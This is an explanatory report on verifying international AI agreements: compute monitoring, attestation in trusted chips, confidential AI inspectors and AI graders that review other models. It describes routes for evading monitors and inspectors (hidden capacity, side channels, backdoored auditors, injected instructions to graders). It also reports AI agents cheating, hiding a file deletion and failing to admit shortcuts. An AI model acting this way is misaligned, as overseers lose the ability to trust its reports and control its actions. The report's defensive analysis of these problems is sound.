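| Count chips | Compare sales, export and inspection records | Monitor factories, count chips, install cameras |
| Recognise training | Classify power readings and other signals | Install and protect meters, secure the chips |
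| Account for chip time | Help to find inconsistencies in the register | Keep the register, re-run samples in a trusted data centre |
| Judge a suspected violation | Assemble the evidence | Interview staff, inspect the site, hear the operator's explanation |

AI is most useful in the first step, where there are far more images and documents than people can review. In the other steps, faster analysis helps little without access and trusted equipment. As with NET-VISA, the analysis may not need a frontier model, since both chip-level classifiers are random forests, a standard method in which many simple decision trees vote.

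An AI inspectorate may find it hard to recruit experts. International weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. An inspectorate that wasted its experts' time on false alarms would soon have too few available for other inspections.

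### When nearly every site is innocent

In a hypothetical example, an agreement covers 10,000 sites, five of which violate it. A detector flags 95% of the violating sites and 1% of the others. On average, it produces 4.75 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in 22 is true.

Odds make it easier to see what a second check adds. Before any check, the odds that a given site is a violator are 5 to 9,995, or about 1 to 2,000. An alarm multiplies these odds by 95, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, giving about 1 to 21. If a second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, a second alarm multiplies the odds by 95 again, giving about 4.5 to 1.

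| Checks that must raise an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 4.75 | 100 | 1 in 22 |
| Both checks, with independent mistakes | 4.5 | 1 | 4 in 5 |
| Both checks, when half the first's false alarms also fool the second | 4.5 | 50 | 1 in 12 |

Requiring both alarms raises the share of violators that escape from 5% to nearly 10%. Most governments would probably accept that in return for 99 fewer false alarms. But the last row shows how much this benefit depends on the alarms being independent. A power meter and a classifier that uses the chips' own power readings could both register the same innocent power rhythm as training. Running a second AI model on the same readings might help even less. Re-running declared work or interviewing staff would be a better second check, because an innocent power rhythm would not affect either.

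The number of false alarms also depends on how often the detector runs. If it screened all 10,000 sites every month and made new errors each time, it would raise about 1,200 false alarms a year.

### Automatic inspections

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a treaty organisation in which unusual computing activity could automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without a political decision. The organisation would continuously monitor power-grid data, chip exports, cloud use and readings that operators volunteered. Inspectors would also visit the largest facilities routinely, and others after an anomaly or at a state's request.

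They favour an automatic trigger because states are often unwilling to accuse one another. They write that under earlier arms-control agreements, states did not use formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful protector. The trigger would apply equally to allies of the United States or China, and nobody would have to make the accusation.

Speed is another argument for it. A site with 100,000 H100 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days. A council could well need three weeks to approve an inspection, and by then the run would have finished. Inspectors could still examine the records, but someone could already have copied the model elsewhere.

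With the detector in the invented example, though, automatic inspections would mean visiting about 20 innocent sites for every guilty one. Each visit could expose commercial or military secrets, and neighbours and investors might assume the site was guilty. After dozens of baseless inspections, governments would find it easier to dismiss one that found a violation.

Before any inspection, the first alarm could automatically trigger a confidential request for the site's register and a few random re-runs, due within a few days. If the operator refused or the results did not match, an inspection would follow without a vote. With the example's error rates, and if mistakes were independent, inspectors would make five or six such visits instead of 105. Random visits to other sites would also help, because an inspection would no longer imply wrongdoing.

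Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how to set the triggers. This is partly a political choice, and governments would have to revisit it as chips and training methods changed. Whoever adjusts the alarm threshold could quietly protect an ally by raising it. The parties should therefore agree on acceptable rates of misses and false alarms in advance, and test every change on declared training runs and known innocent sites before it takes effect.

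## AI inspectors for confidential data

To check a suspicious training run, inspectors may have to read a developer's code, data and records. A human inspector who has seen how a rival trains its models will remember it, even if she has signed a secrecy agreement. An AI inspector could read the same files and answer one agreed question. The parties could then erase the AI.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) compares the use of AI inspectors with nuclear inspections. Programmers can write code that stores and transmits only what the job requires, and every party can examine that code beforehand, whereas nobody can examine a person's memory. The comparison suits ordinary programs better than language models. Two governments can confirm which model is running, but they cannot work out from its billions of parameters how it will answer every question, so an AI inspector could give a wrong answer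 even if it keeps every secret.

Inspectors also have confidential information to protect. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who sees the test in advance can train the model to pass it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluations have to protect both parties' confidential information, and that current methods protect the evaluator's especially poorly.

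### From two millionaires to a language model

In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing how much money they have. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that cryptography can solve it. But cryptographic methods require the question to be written as an exact calculation, and "does this company store its customers' data safely?" is harder to express that way than a comparison of two numbers.

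*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, January 2025) proposes using a language model for such questions. The parties first agree on the model, its instructions, what it may read and which answers it may give. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company handles personal data insecurely. The model reads the company's code and can output only YES or NO. It must also keep nothing afterwards, so that one company's secrets cannot affect its answer about the next.

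Shumailov and colleagues illustrate what full assurance would require by imagining a chip that can run only one publicly available model. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut its power after each use to clear its memory.

They conceded that models were not yet good enough. In a small test, they gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 1,000 random networks of 5 to 25 points and asked whether any two connected points had the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the correct colourings. Today's models are far better, but an AI inspector should still leave the arithmetic to ordinary software, because the model in the test wrote a correct checking program more often than it did the checking correctly itself.

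### How the prototype works

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, September 2026) describes a working prototype of this idea. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can prove which program it is running. The chip encrypts this area's memory, so the computer's owner, or anyone else who controls the rest of the computer, sees only scrambled data.

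The proof is called attestation, and it works like this:

1. A party sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number together, using a secret key that the hardware protects.
4. The party checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer vouches for, and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it approved.

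In symbols, the chip sends

signature = Sign(secret key; fingerprint of the program, random number)

Without the random number, a cheat could run the honest program once, save the signature and present it again after switching to another program.

In Duddu and He's design, the chip also signs fingerprints of the model, each party's input and the final answer. A party can then confirm that the approved model produced this answer from those inputs, without seeing anyone else's data.

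The fingerprint has to cover everything that could change the answer. If it leaves out a setting, an attacker can change how the program behaves and still pass the check. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized this weakness.

A model can still reveal secrets in its answers when its computation is hidden. Duddu and He therefore used software during training to disturb their models' internal calculations in whatever way made a leak most likely, then adjusted the models to keep the secret anyway. A second model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, checks every answer and triggers a rewrite if it finds a protected item, even a paraphrased one. The system also generates a fixed amount of text each time, because the time taken would otherwise reveal the answer's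 length.

### Three tasks for the prototype

Duddu and He tested three small open models, Ministral-8B, Gemma-2-9b and OLMo-2-7B, on three tasks. In the simplest, one party supplied a confidential document and the others asked questions about it. In another, each party had a private set of short texts, and the model reported only which categories appeared in every set. In the last, the model had to answer questions using a private database of 1,000 passages without revealing which passages were relevant.

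The table gives the range across the three models. Accuracy measures how closely the answers matched the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect score. The leak rates are for questions that Duddu and He designed to extract secrets.

| Task | Accuracy before protection | Accuracy with protection | Leaks before protection | Leaks with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 0.64–0.81 | 0.62–0.80 | 59–100% | 1–3% |
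| Categories shared by all sets | 0.68–0.78 | 0.64–0.69 | 49–100% | 2–4% |
| Questions to a database | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.67 | 80–100% | 0–3% |

The figures before protection come from models that were already inside a trusted execution environment, so secure hardware alone did little against a cunning question. The extra training and the output check provided most of the protection, usually with a small loss of accuracy, but Gemma's score on the shared categories fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The models also lost some general ability, scoring between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points lower on two standard tests of knowledge and common sense.

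An unprotected answer to a question about a document took two or three seconds. Checking it took almost nine seconds more, and rewriting a flagged answer took another 29 seconds. Attestation added less than 0.2% to the running time. Purely cryptographic methods, which don't depend on a trusted chip, are far slower. Duddu and He cite one that takes about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word) with a model of similar size, so a 20-token answer would take about 100 minutes.

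The database task takes more computation as the database grows, because the model has to read every passage to hide which one contains the answer. Duddu and He consider this impractical beyond 100,000 records. Large data centres could produce longer logs than that, in which case ordinary software would have to condense them first.

The leak rates are also minimums, because Duddu and He counted only leaks of the names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers that their software found. An AI company's most valuable secret may be a training trick described in ordinary words, which such software would miss. Duddu and He also removed questions whose correct answer was sensitive. Arms-control questions will often have sensitive answers, so the parties would have to agree on how much an answer may reveal.

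A leak rate of 3% is too high if the other side can keep asking questions. If each hostile question has an independent 3% chance of extracting a secret, 100 of them have a 95% chance of extracting at least one. The parties should therefore fix the questions in advance and, where they can, allow only yes-or-no answers. Even then they need to limit the number of questions, because 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one number among a million.

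### Could the United States and China trust the same chip?

Duddu and He assume that every party trusts the chip's manufacturer. They also exclude side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing, power use or memory access patterns, without breaking the encryption.

The prototype ran on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, both from American companies. A Chinese official would worry that the US government might secretly ask one of them for help. According to Gloria Z, anyone who controls the manufacturer's keys could in principle sign a valid statement about any program, even without having the chip. Using Huawei's chips instead would give American officials the same worry.

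Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, that nobody can feasibly verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip. Techniques for doing so may exist, but they would destroy the chip, so taking it apart does not solve the problem.

Side channels matter more between states than in business. Gloria Z describes attacks that made processors expose protected memory, and one that altered a chip's voltage to cause errors that revealed a key. Manufacturers designed the chips' protection mainly against hostile software. Commercial data centres use guards and cameras to keep intruders away from the machines, but a government under inspection may control the guards. Harack expects today's technology to be good enough for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it to protect state secrets from a determined great power.

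Gloria Z is more hopeful about the long term. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use this kind of hardware to offer private AI services, so companies have a commercial reason to fix its flaws. Open chip designs also let outsiders check more of the hardware. But companies gain little by defending against an attacker as strong as a state, so governments would probably have to pay for that protection.

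US-China diplomacy on AI is at an early stage. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and China announced a new dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit. The US government had issued no matching statement when Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, in which it warned that disputes over access, verification and security could disrupt the talks.

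Technical proof has attracted some interest in China. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, calls for tamper-evident records of what AI systems do, and notes that cryptography can prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Shih, Song and colleagues, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), discuss approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities. Neither government seems likely to accept Duddu and He's two assumptions for military data today, but they might accept them for a trial on a commercial model whose loss would do less harm.

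### A neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues try to reduce how much the two sides must trust any one chip. The two sides would jointly build, guard and maintain a neutral data centre, where neither could see the other's data. The inspected state's own data centres would produce a fingerprint of their data as they worked and send only the fingerprint to the other side. Later, the state would bring the data to the neutral site, where a computer would check that it matched the fingerprint before running the inspection.

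The fingerprints could come from protected areas in the AI chips, as in the prototype, or from separate devices that record network traffic. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months of focused effort to develop. The devices are simple enough for an older type of factory to make, so the two sides could make them together. The cost and difficulty of installing them at scale are still unknown. A site that used both methods would have two independent sources of evidence, so a cheater would have to defeat both.

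The two countries could also run each inspection twice, once on American chips and once on Chinese ones. A false answer from one machine would show up as a disagreement between the two. But both machines would hold the secrets, and either could leak them, so running the inspection twice also raises the risk of a leak.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate already assumes fast technical progress and highly sensitive uses of AI. It also depends on political will, which is harder to predict.

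### Evaluations that neither side could see into

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined piloted the hardware with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied test data, each on its own server and each with a made-up copy in the same format. A researcher used the made-up copies to write the evaluation code. The real files were encrypted and sent to a protected Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud only after both organisations had read and approved the code.

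The H100 ran the model on the test data and sent the results to the researcher who had proposed the evaluation. The system then shut down and deleted what was left. The process took 28 minutes, of which the computation took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation, even though they were all on the same call.

The pilot put no real secrets at risk. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's, and tested it on five rows of a public biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. Harack writes that the partners used private data, but OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that the data and the model were public.

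A trial in August 2026 used real secrets. An American evaluation group, AVERI, and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the responses. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare this to an exam that the student has not seen in advance. The evaluation ran in Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on the chips to protect their questions from Google. That may be reasonable with a company that has a reputation to protect, but a treaty partner would want the machines to be somewhere else.

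The United States government is also interested. NIST, its standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners.

Both trials used approved code, rather than an AI inspector, to test AI. An AI inspector would also have to interpret unfamiliar records and reach a conclusion, which is much harder to approve in advance.

### An auditor that asks for missing files

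Forethought proposes an AI auditor that would work more like a human investigator. Two organisations would hire it together and agree on the questions. It would read everything the inspected organisation provided and request anything important that seemed to be missing. It would then report its answers, how good its access had been, and whether anyone had tried to mislead it. Both organisations would receive the report, and the auditor's servers would then delete the data.

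The statement about access improves on a bare YES or NO, because a confident answer based on half the files is worse than no answer. But a written report can leak far more than a one-word answer. Forethought thinks the most useful versions would need very high reliability and would be technically difficult. It suggests starting with legal, financial and supply-chain audits, where mistakes would matter less than in arms control.

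The auditor's developer could train it to answer NO whenever a certain phrase appears in the files. Attestation would not expose this backdoor, because the fingerprint would still match the approved model, which already contains it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries could build an evaluation tool together. If both governments chose the training data and watched the training, a backdoor would be harder to hide. They would still have to test the auditor for unintentional errors, including any tendency to judge similar models too leniently.

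The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work suggests using a trusted execution environment to prove that the model being evaluated is the one the developer trained or deployed.

### Did any training run exceed the limit?

Suppose a treaty limits the total computation behind any model to 10²⁶ operations, including later training. An AI inspector receives a year of records from one company and may answer YES, NO or CANNOT TELL. The records include these three jobs:

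| Job | Company's description | Starting point | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | New language model | Nothing | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| B | Customer-service project | Final version of A | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| C | Programming assistant | Final version of B | 4 × 10²⁵ |

B continues A, and C continues B, so the last model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total, which is over the limit. A program that looked only for large jobs would return NO, because no single job exceeds the limit. Real records would not list the starting points in a column, so the inspector would have to find them by reading the code, where one job loads a file that another job saved under a different name. A language model is useful for this step. Once it has linked the jobs, ordinary software can add up the operations, and the inspector returns YES.

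**False records** could prevent this. A fingerprint taken on the day of the job shows that nobody has changed the record since, but the record could have been false from the start. Inspectors would still need to re-run samples and account for the chips' time, as in any other check of a data centre's register.

The company could also leave jobs out of its records. Gloria Z explains that attestation covers one protected area, and the same machine could be running another that nobody has declared. She calculates that if a data centre with 10,000 chips hid 1% of its capacity, it could perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 100 days. At the same rate, 10²⁶ operations would take more than 30 years, so enforcing a stricter limit also requires more complete records.

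One remedy she describes is a surprise challenge, in which the inspector makes a chip run a quick calculation using the declared model. If the chip is busy with a different model, it cannot load the declared one in time. Forethought suggests building a prototype that tries to detect whether its whole environment is fake. Such a prototype would be worth having before anyone relies on an AI inspector.

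**A wrong answer** could come from a mistake by the inspector or a trick by the company. The company could rename files to hide the links between jobs, or add comments to its code telling the inspector to treat the jobs as unrelated. Shumailov and colleagues point out that full attestation in practice requires an open model, which anyone can download. The company could therefore keep rewriting its comments until its own copy of the inspector answered NO.

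To make inspectors harder to trick, the parties could approve several and draw one by lot after the company had submitted the fingerprints of its records. A trick would then have to work on every inspector. The parties could also measure how often an inspector misses violations by testing it on invented records that contain them. Dangerous models may be too rare to provide the 300 or so examples this test needs, but invented records are easy to produce. A clever cheat may not resemble any of the invented records, however.

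The AI inspector needs to be able to answer CANNOT TELL, because if it had to choose without enough evidence, it could wrongly accuse or clear a company. But this option gives a company with something to hide a reason to keep messy records. After that answer, the treaty should therefore give the company a short time to supply better records and require a human inspection if it doesn't.

The hardware poses a greater risk of leaks than the answer, which is one of three words and so reveals very little. Someone might exploit a side channel, obtain the manufacturer's keys or recover data that the chip had failed to erase. In 2025, Shumailov and colleagues noted that Nvidia's H100 and H200 had no built-in way to guarantee that no data remained, so operators had to isolate the machines and switch the power off and on between uses. The staff of a neutral data centre would have to do this after every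 inspection, with both countries watching.

Finally, suppose the answer is YES and the company's government denies it. The evidence is sealed, so other states have only a machine's one-word answer, which is too little to justify sanctions. The treaty could let a different inspector examine the same records and, if it reached the same answer, reveal which three jobs it had linked. A small team from both countries could then look only at the code that loads one model into the next. Its members would remember what they saw, but that would be a few lines of code instead of the company's entire training method.

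## AI systems that test other AI systems

Records of a training run can show how much computation was used to train a model, but officials also need to know how the model behaves. To find out, testers give it thousands of tasks. Safety institutes and companies increasingly leave the review of what it did to an AI grader, a model that scores or judges another model's behaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models now commonly review an AI agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

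### How a grader works

Ordinary software can mark a multiple-choice test, but an AI grader is useful for questions that are harder to settle, such as whether an agent broke the rules while reaching a correct result. The grader receives the tested model's output and a description of what to look for, and it returns a label or a score.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a grader to look for cheating, which it defined as going outside the scope of a task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibited. The grader read the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning and actions, and labelled each action and the run as a whole. Staff revised the grader several times to reduce false alarms. They also tested it on cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how much it missed. The grader may still miss some cheating, so the institute treats its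 results as minimum figures.

In the United States, NIST used a similar tool on old test records, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating that it reported. NIST acknowledges that the tool could still have missed some cases.

People could not read all the records of AI runs themselves. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs before it found the Medicare breach. Reading one billion runs at one minute each would take more than 9,000 people a year of work, and the record of a long task takes far more than a minute to read.

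Testers can ask a model whether it cheated, but the answers are unreliable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in the British tests took banned shortcuts. When testers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models acknowledged less than half the time that taking them was wrong.

### Many copies of older models

Brundage argues for AI graders on the grounds that running a model takes so much less computation than training it that many copies of older models could examine each new one. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to process one token. With the 10²⁶ operations of a large training run, a model with 100 billion parameters could therefore process 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens, or five billion test records of 100,000 tokens each. Even 1% of that computation would be enough for 50 million records.

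Brundage suggests that testers could also run one older model thousands or millions of times on the same record, or let it reason for much longer than usual. They could train graders for a single job, such as detecting deception, at which a specialized model might beat a more capable general one. He admits that the same low running cost would let someone deploy an unsafe model on a large scale.

Repeated grading removes only random mistakes. If a grader overlooks a certain trick in 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the majority verdict of 100 attempts will almost always be right. But a grader that has never learned to recognise the trick will still miss it after a million attempts. Using several different models helps only if they have different weaknesses, so Brundage's argument depends on how often models make the same mistakes.

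### Measuring similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, began by devising a measure of similarity. Simple agreement is misleading because accurate models agree a lot anyway. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The new measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), therefore has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

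CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models pick the same option, based on the probability each gives to every option. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and every question has n options, then

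chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

The last part is divided by n − 1 because two models that are both wrong would choose the same wrong option only by chance. A score of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent ones, and higher scores mean their mistakes overlap more.

For example, suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 four-option questions correctly and always put all their probability on one option. Both are right on 75 questions and both are wrong on 15. They choose the same wrong option on ten of those 15, so they give the same answer to 85 questions. Chance agreement is about 0.65, and CAPA is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.57. An older measure would give 0.69 because it counts the models as agreeing whenever both are right or both are wrong, including on the five questions where they chose different wrong options.

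### Higher scores for similar models

Goel and colleagues tested whether graders give higher scores to models that resemble them. They had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions, once by choosing from a list of options and once in their own words. Nine graders marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key. The multiple-choice answers showed how accurate each model was and how similar it was to each grader.

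One of the graders, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model had answered 51% correctly, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

All nine graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because an accurate model deserves a high score and also tends to agree with a capable grader. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but all remained statistically significant. Many public rankings exclude the grader's own model to avoid favouritism, but this is not enough if the grader also overrates other models that make the same mistakes.

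The experiment does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Proving that would require making a model less similar to the grader without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem. One obvious explanation is that a grader without an answer key will accept a wrong answer from another model if it would have given the same answer itself. Safety tests often lack an answer key because nobody has written down the correct verdict for every run.

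### Better models share more mistakes

Goel and colleagues found that the problem grows as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions explained little of this. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind that people use as graders.

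Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern on two public leaderboards. They looked at questions that two models had both answered incorrectly and counted how often the wrong answers matched:

| Public leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
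| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now well behind the best. The exact figures will have changed, and judging an agent's behaviour is a different task from answering exam questions.

Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each developer as a grader. These graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. They underrated more accurate ones, because a grader that gets a question wrong cannot recognise a correct answer to it.

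The second error is a problem for Brundage's plan, in which older models test newer, usually better ones. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model can solve a laboratory problem that would hold up someone building a biological weapon. If the older model grades against a wrong solution, it may mark the right one as a failure, and the institute will think the new model is safer than it is. For tests of dangerous knowledge, the grader therefore needs an answer key from human experts.

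### Two graders that each miss 10%

Suppose two graders each miss 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. More generally, if p is each grader's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses,

share missed by both = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two graders each miss 10% of violations and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss the same violation 5.5% of the time (0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9). The second grader then catches 45% of the violations the first one misses, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

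Adding more graders may not help much. The table assumes that all the graders reach the same verdict on some violations and make mistakes independently on the rest.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both of two graders | Missed by all of ten graders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | Almost none |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, eight more graders reduce the misses by only half a percentage point.

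The correlation of 0.5 is invented, and the 60% on the Helm leaderboard can't replace it. The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but two graders that both overlook a violation always make the same error. Each institute would have to measure the correlation for its own graders.

Kim and colleagues found a similar limit in a simulation of hiring. Twenty companies each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been random. Many of those rejected by every company were probably unsuitable, so some of the models' agreement was justified, but an applicant whom the models misjudged would have had far fewer than 20 independent chances.

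### Teams that check less than one agent

An institute might divide a large evaluation among a team of AI agents if it is too much work for one grader. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that such teams can check their work less than a single agent does.

In the main experiment, either one agent or a team of agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, and each programmer wrote one part. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No software could do both on this data, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

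The teams' software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' software. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points for two other recent models, and one to five points for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Good results from a model's teams on one task are therefore weak evidence of how its teams will do on another.

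Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they discovered fewer dangerous results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they discovered. Across the five models, the single agent had an average advantage of 24 points, which fell to four once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes. The same behaviour appeared in the news task but explained the gap there much less clearly.

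Mutual review did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the whole system's safety. A group chat helped in some cases. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety document for the whole team and appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the single agent's level for all five models. The document seems to have made the programmers more cautious, while the safety lead made sure somebody tested the finished program.

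The study covers only Claude models, and the teams were building software and writing consulting proposals, not testing other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also read the record to identify who had tested or fixed what, so a Claude model was grading Claude models. Srinivasan and colleagues limited this risk by requiring the model to quote the record for every behaviour it reported.

If an institute has one agent write the tests, another run them and a third summarise the results, each could plausibly do its own part well while none checks whether the conclusion is right. One agent should have the job of checking the whole evaluation and the authority to repeat any part of it. An official should be accountable for the result, since an agent can't be.

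### Which model should do the grading?

The models an institute might choose differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

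These are some of the 20 models' results, from Gray Swan and Faisal:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of its rate. Small differences between models are less informative because the scores are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, for example, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

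A model's cheating rate is different from its grading error rate. The cheating rate matters more when the grader is an agent that runs the tests itself, because a grader that only reads a record and returns a label has few opportunities to cheat. An agent told to review 500 records could read 50 and report confidently on all 500.

Graders also have to resist prompt injection, since the tested model may write instructions for the grader to approve it. Models seem to rank quite differently on this than on cheating rate. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against such attacks when Gray Swan hid instructions in the material agents had to read. An institute that chose its grader by cheating rate alone might therefore pick one that is easier to manipulate.

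The task is also getting more difficult, because frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, as Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026.

### Checking the graders

Using graders from different developers is the easiest precaution, but it probably helps less than one would hope. Kim and colleagues found that, after accounting for accuracy, two models from the same company gave matching wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies on Helm, and seven points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the developer in predicting matching wrong answers. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test all come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so an institute that wants graders that rarely cheat also has few developers to choose from.

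Models sold under different brands can be nearly identical. A Google model called text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An institute should therefore choose graders by how much their mistakes overlap. Goel and colleagues ask developers to publish models' answers to individual questions along with their overall scores, which would let anyone calculate the overlap.

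For some violations, a second check works better without a language model. For example, a log of network connections can show that an agent left its test environment, even if the agent's explanation sounds innocent.

Human reviewers make different mistakes from models, but they can read only a small sample. Suppose a model completes 100,000 runs, 1,000 of which contain violations. The two graders from the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.5, would disagree about 90 of the violations. People could read those 90 runs and decide which grader was right. The 55 violations that both graders missed would be much harder to find among about 99,000 runs without violations. If people read 500 randomly chosen runs that both graders had approved, they would have a 24% chance of seeing at least one of the missed violations.

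Testers can measure misses more efficiently by planting records of known violations among the real ones and counting how many the graders overlook. If both graders overlooked the same 11 of 200 planted cases, the estimated joint miss rate would be 5.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 10%. This count reflects any correlation between the graders' errors, so testers don't have to assume that the graders are independent. They could measure false alarms in the same way by planting innocent cases.

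Planting records with known answers is a valid test of graders only if they have not seen the cases before. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, and an institute would have to do the same while also protecting confidential information about the tested model. Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to calibrate each combination of grader and tested model, so the institute would need to recalibrate whenever either one changed. Some of the planted records should contain instructions aimed at the grader, and some should come from real incidents with the details altered.

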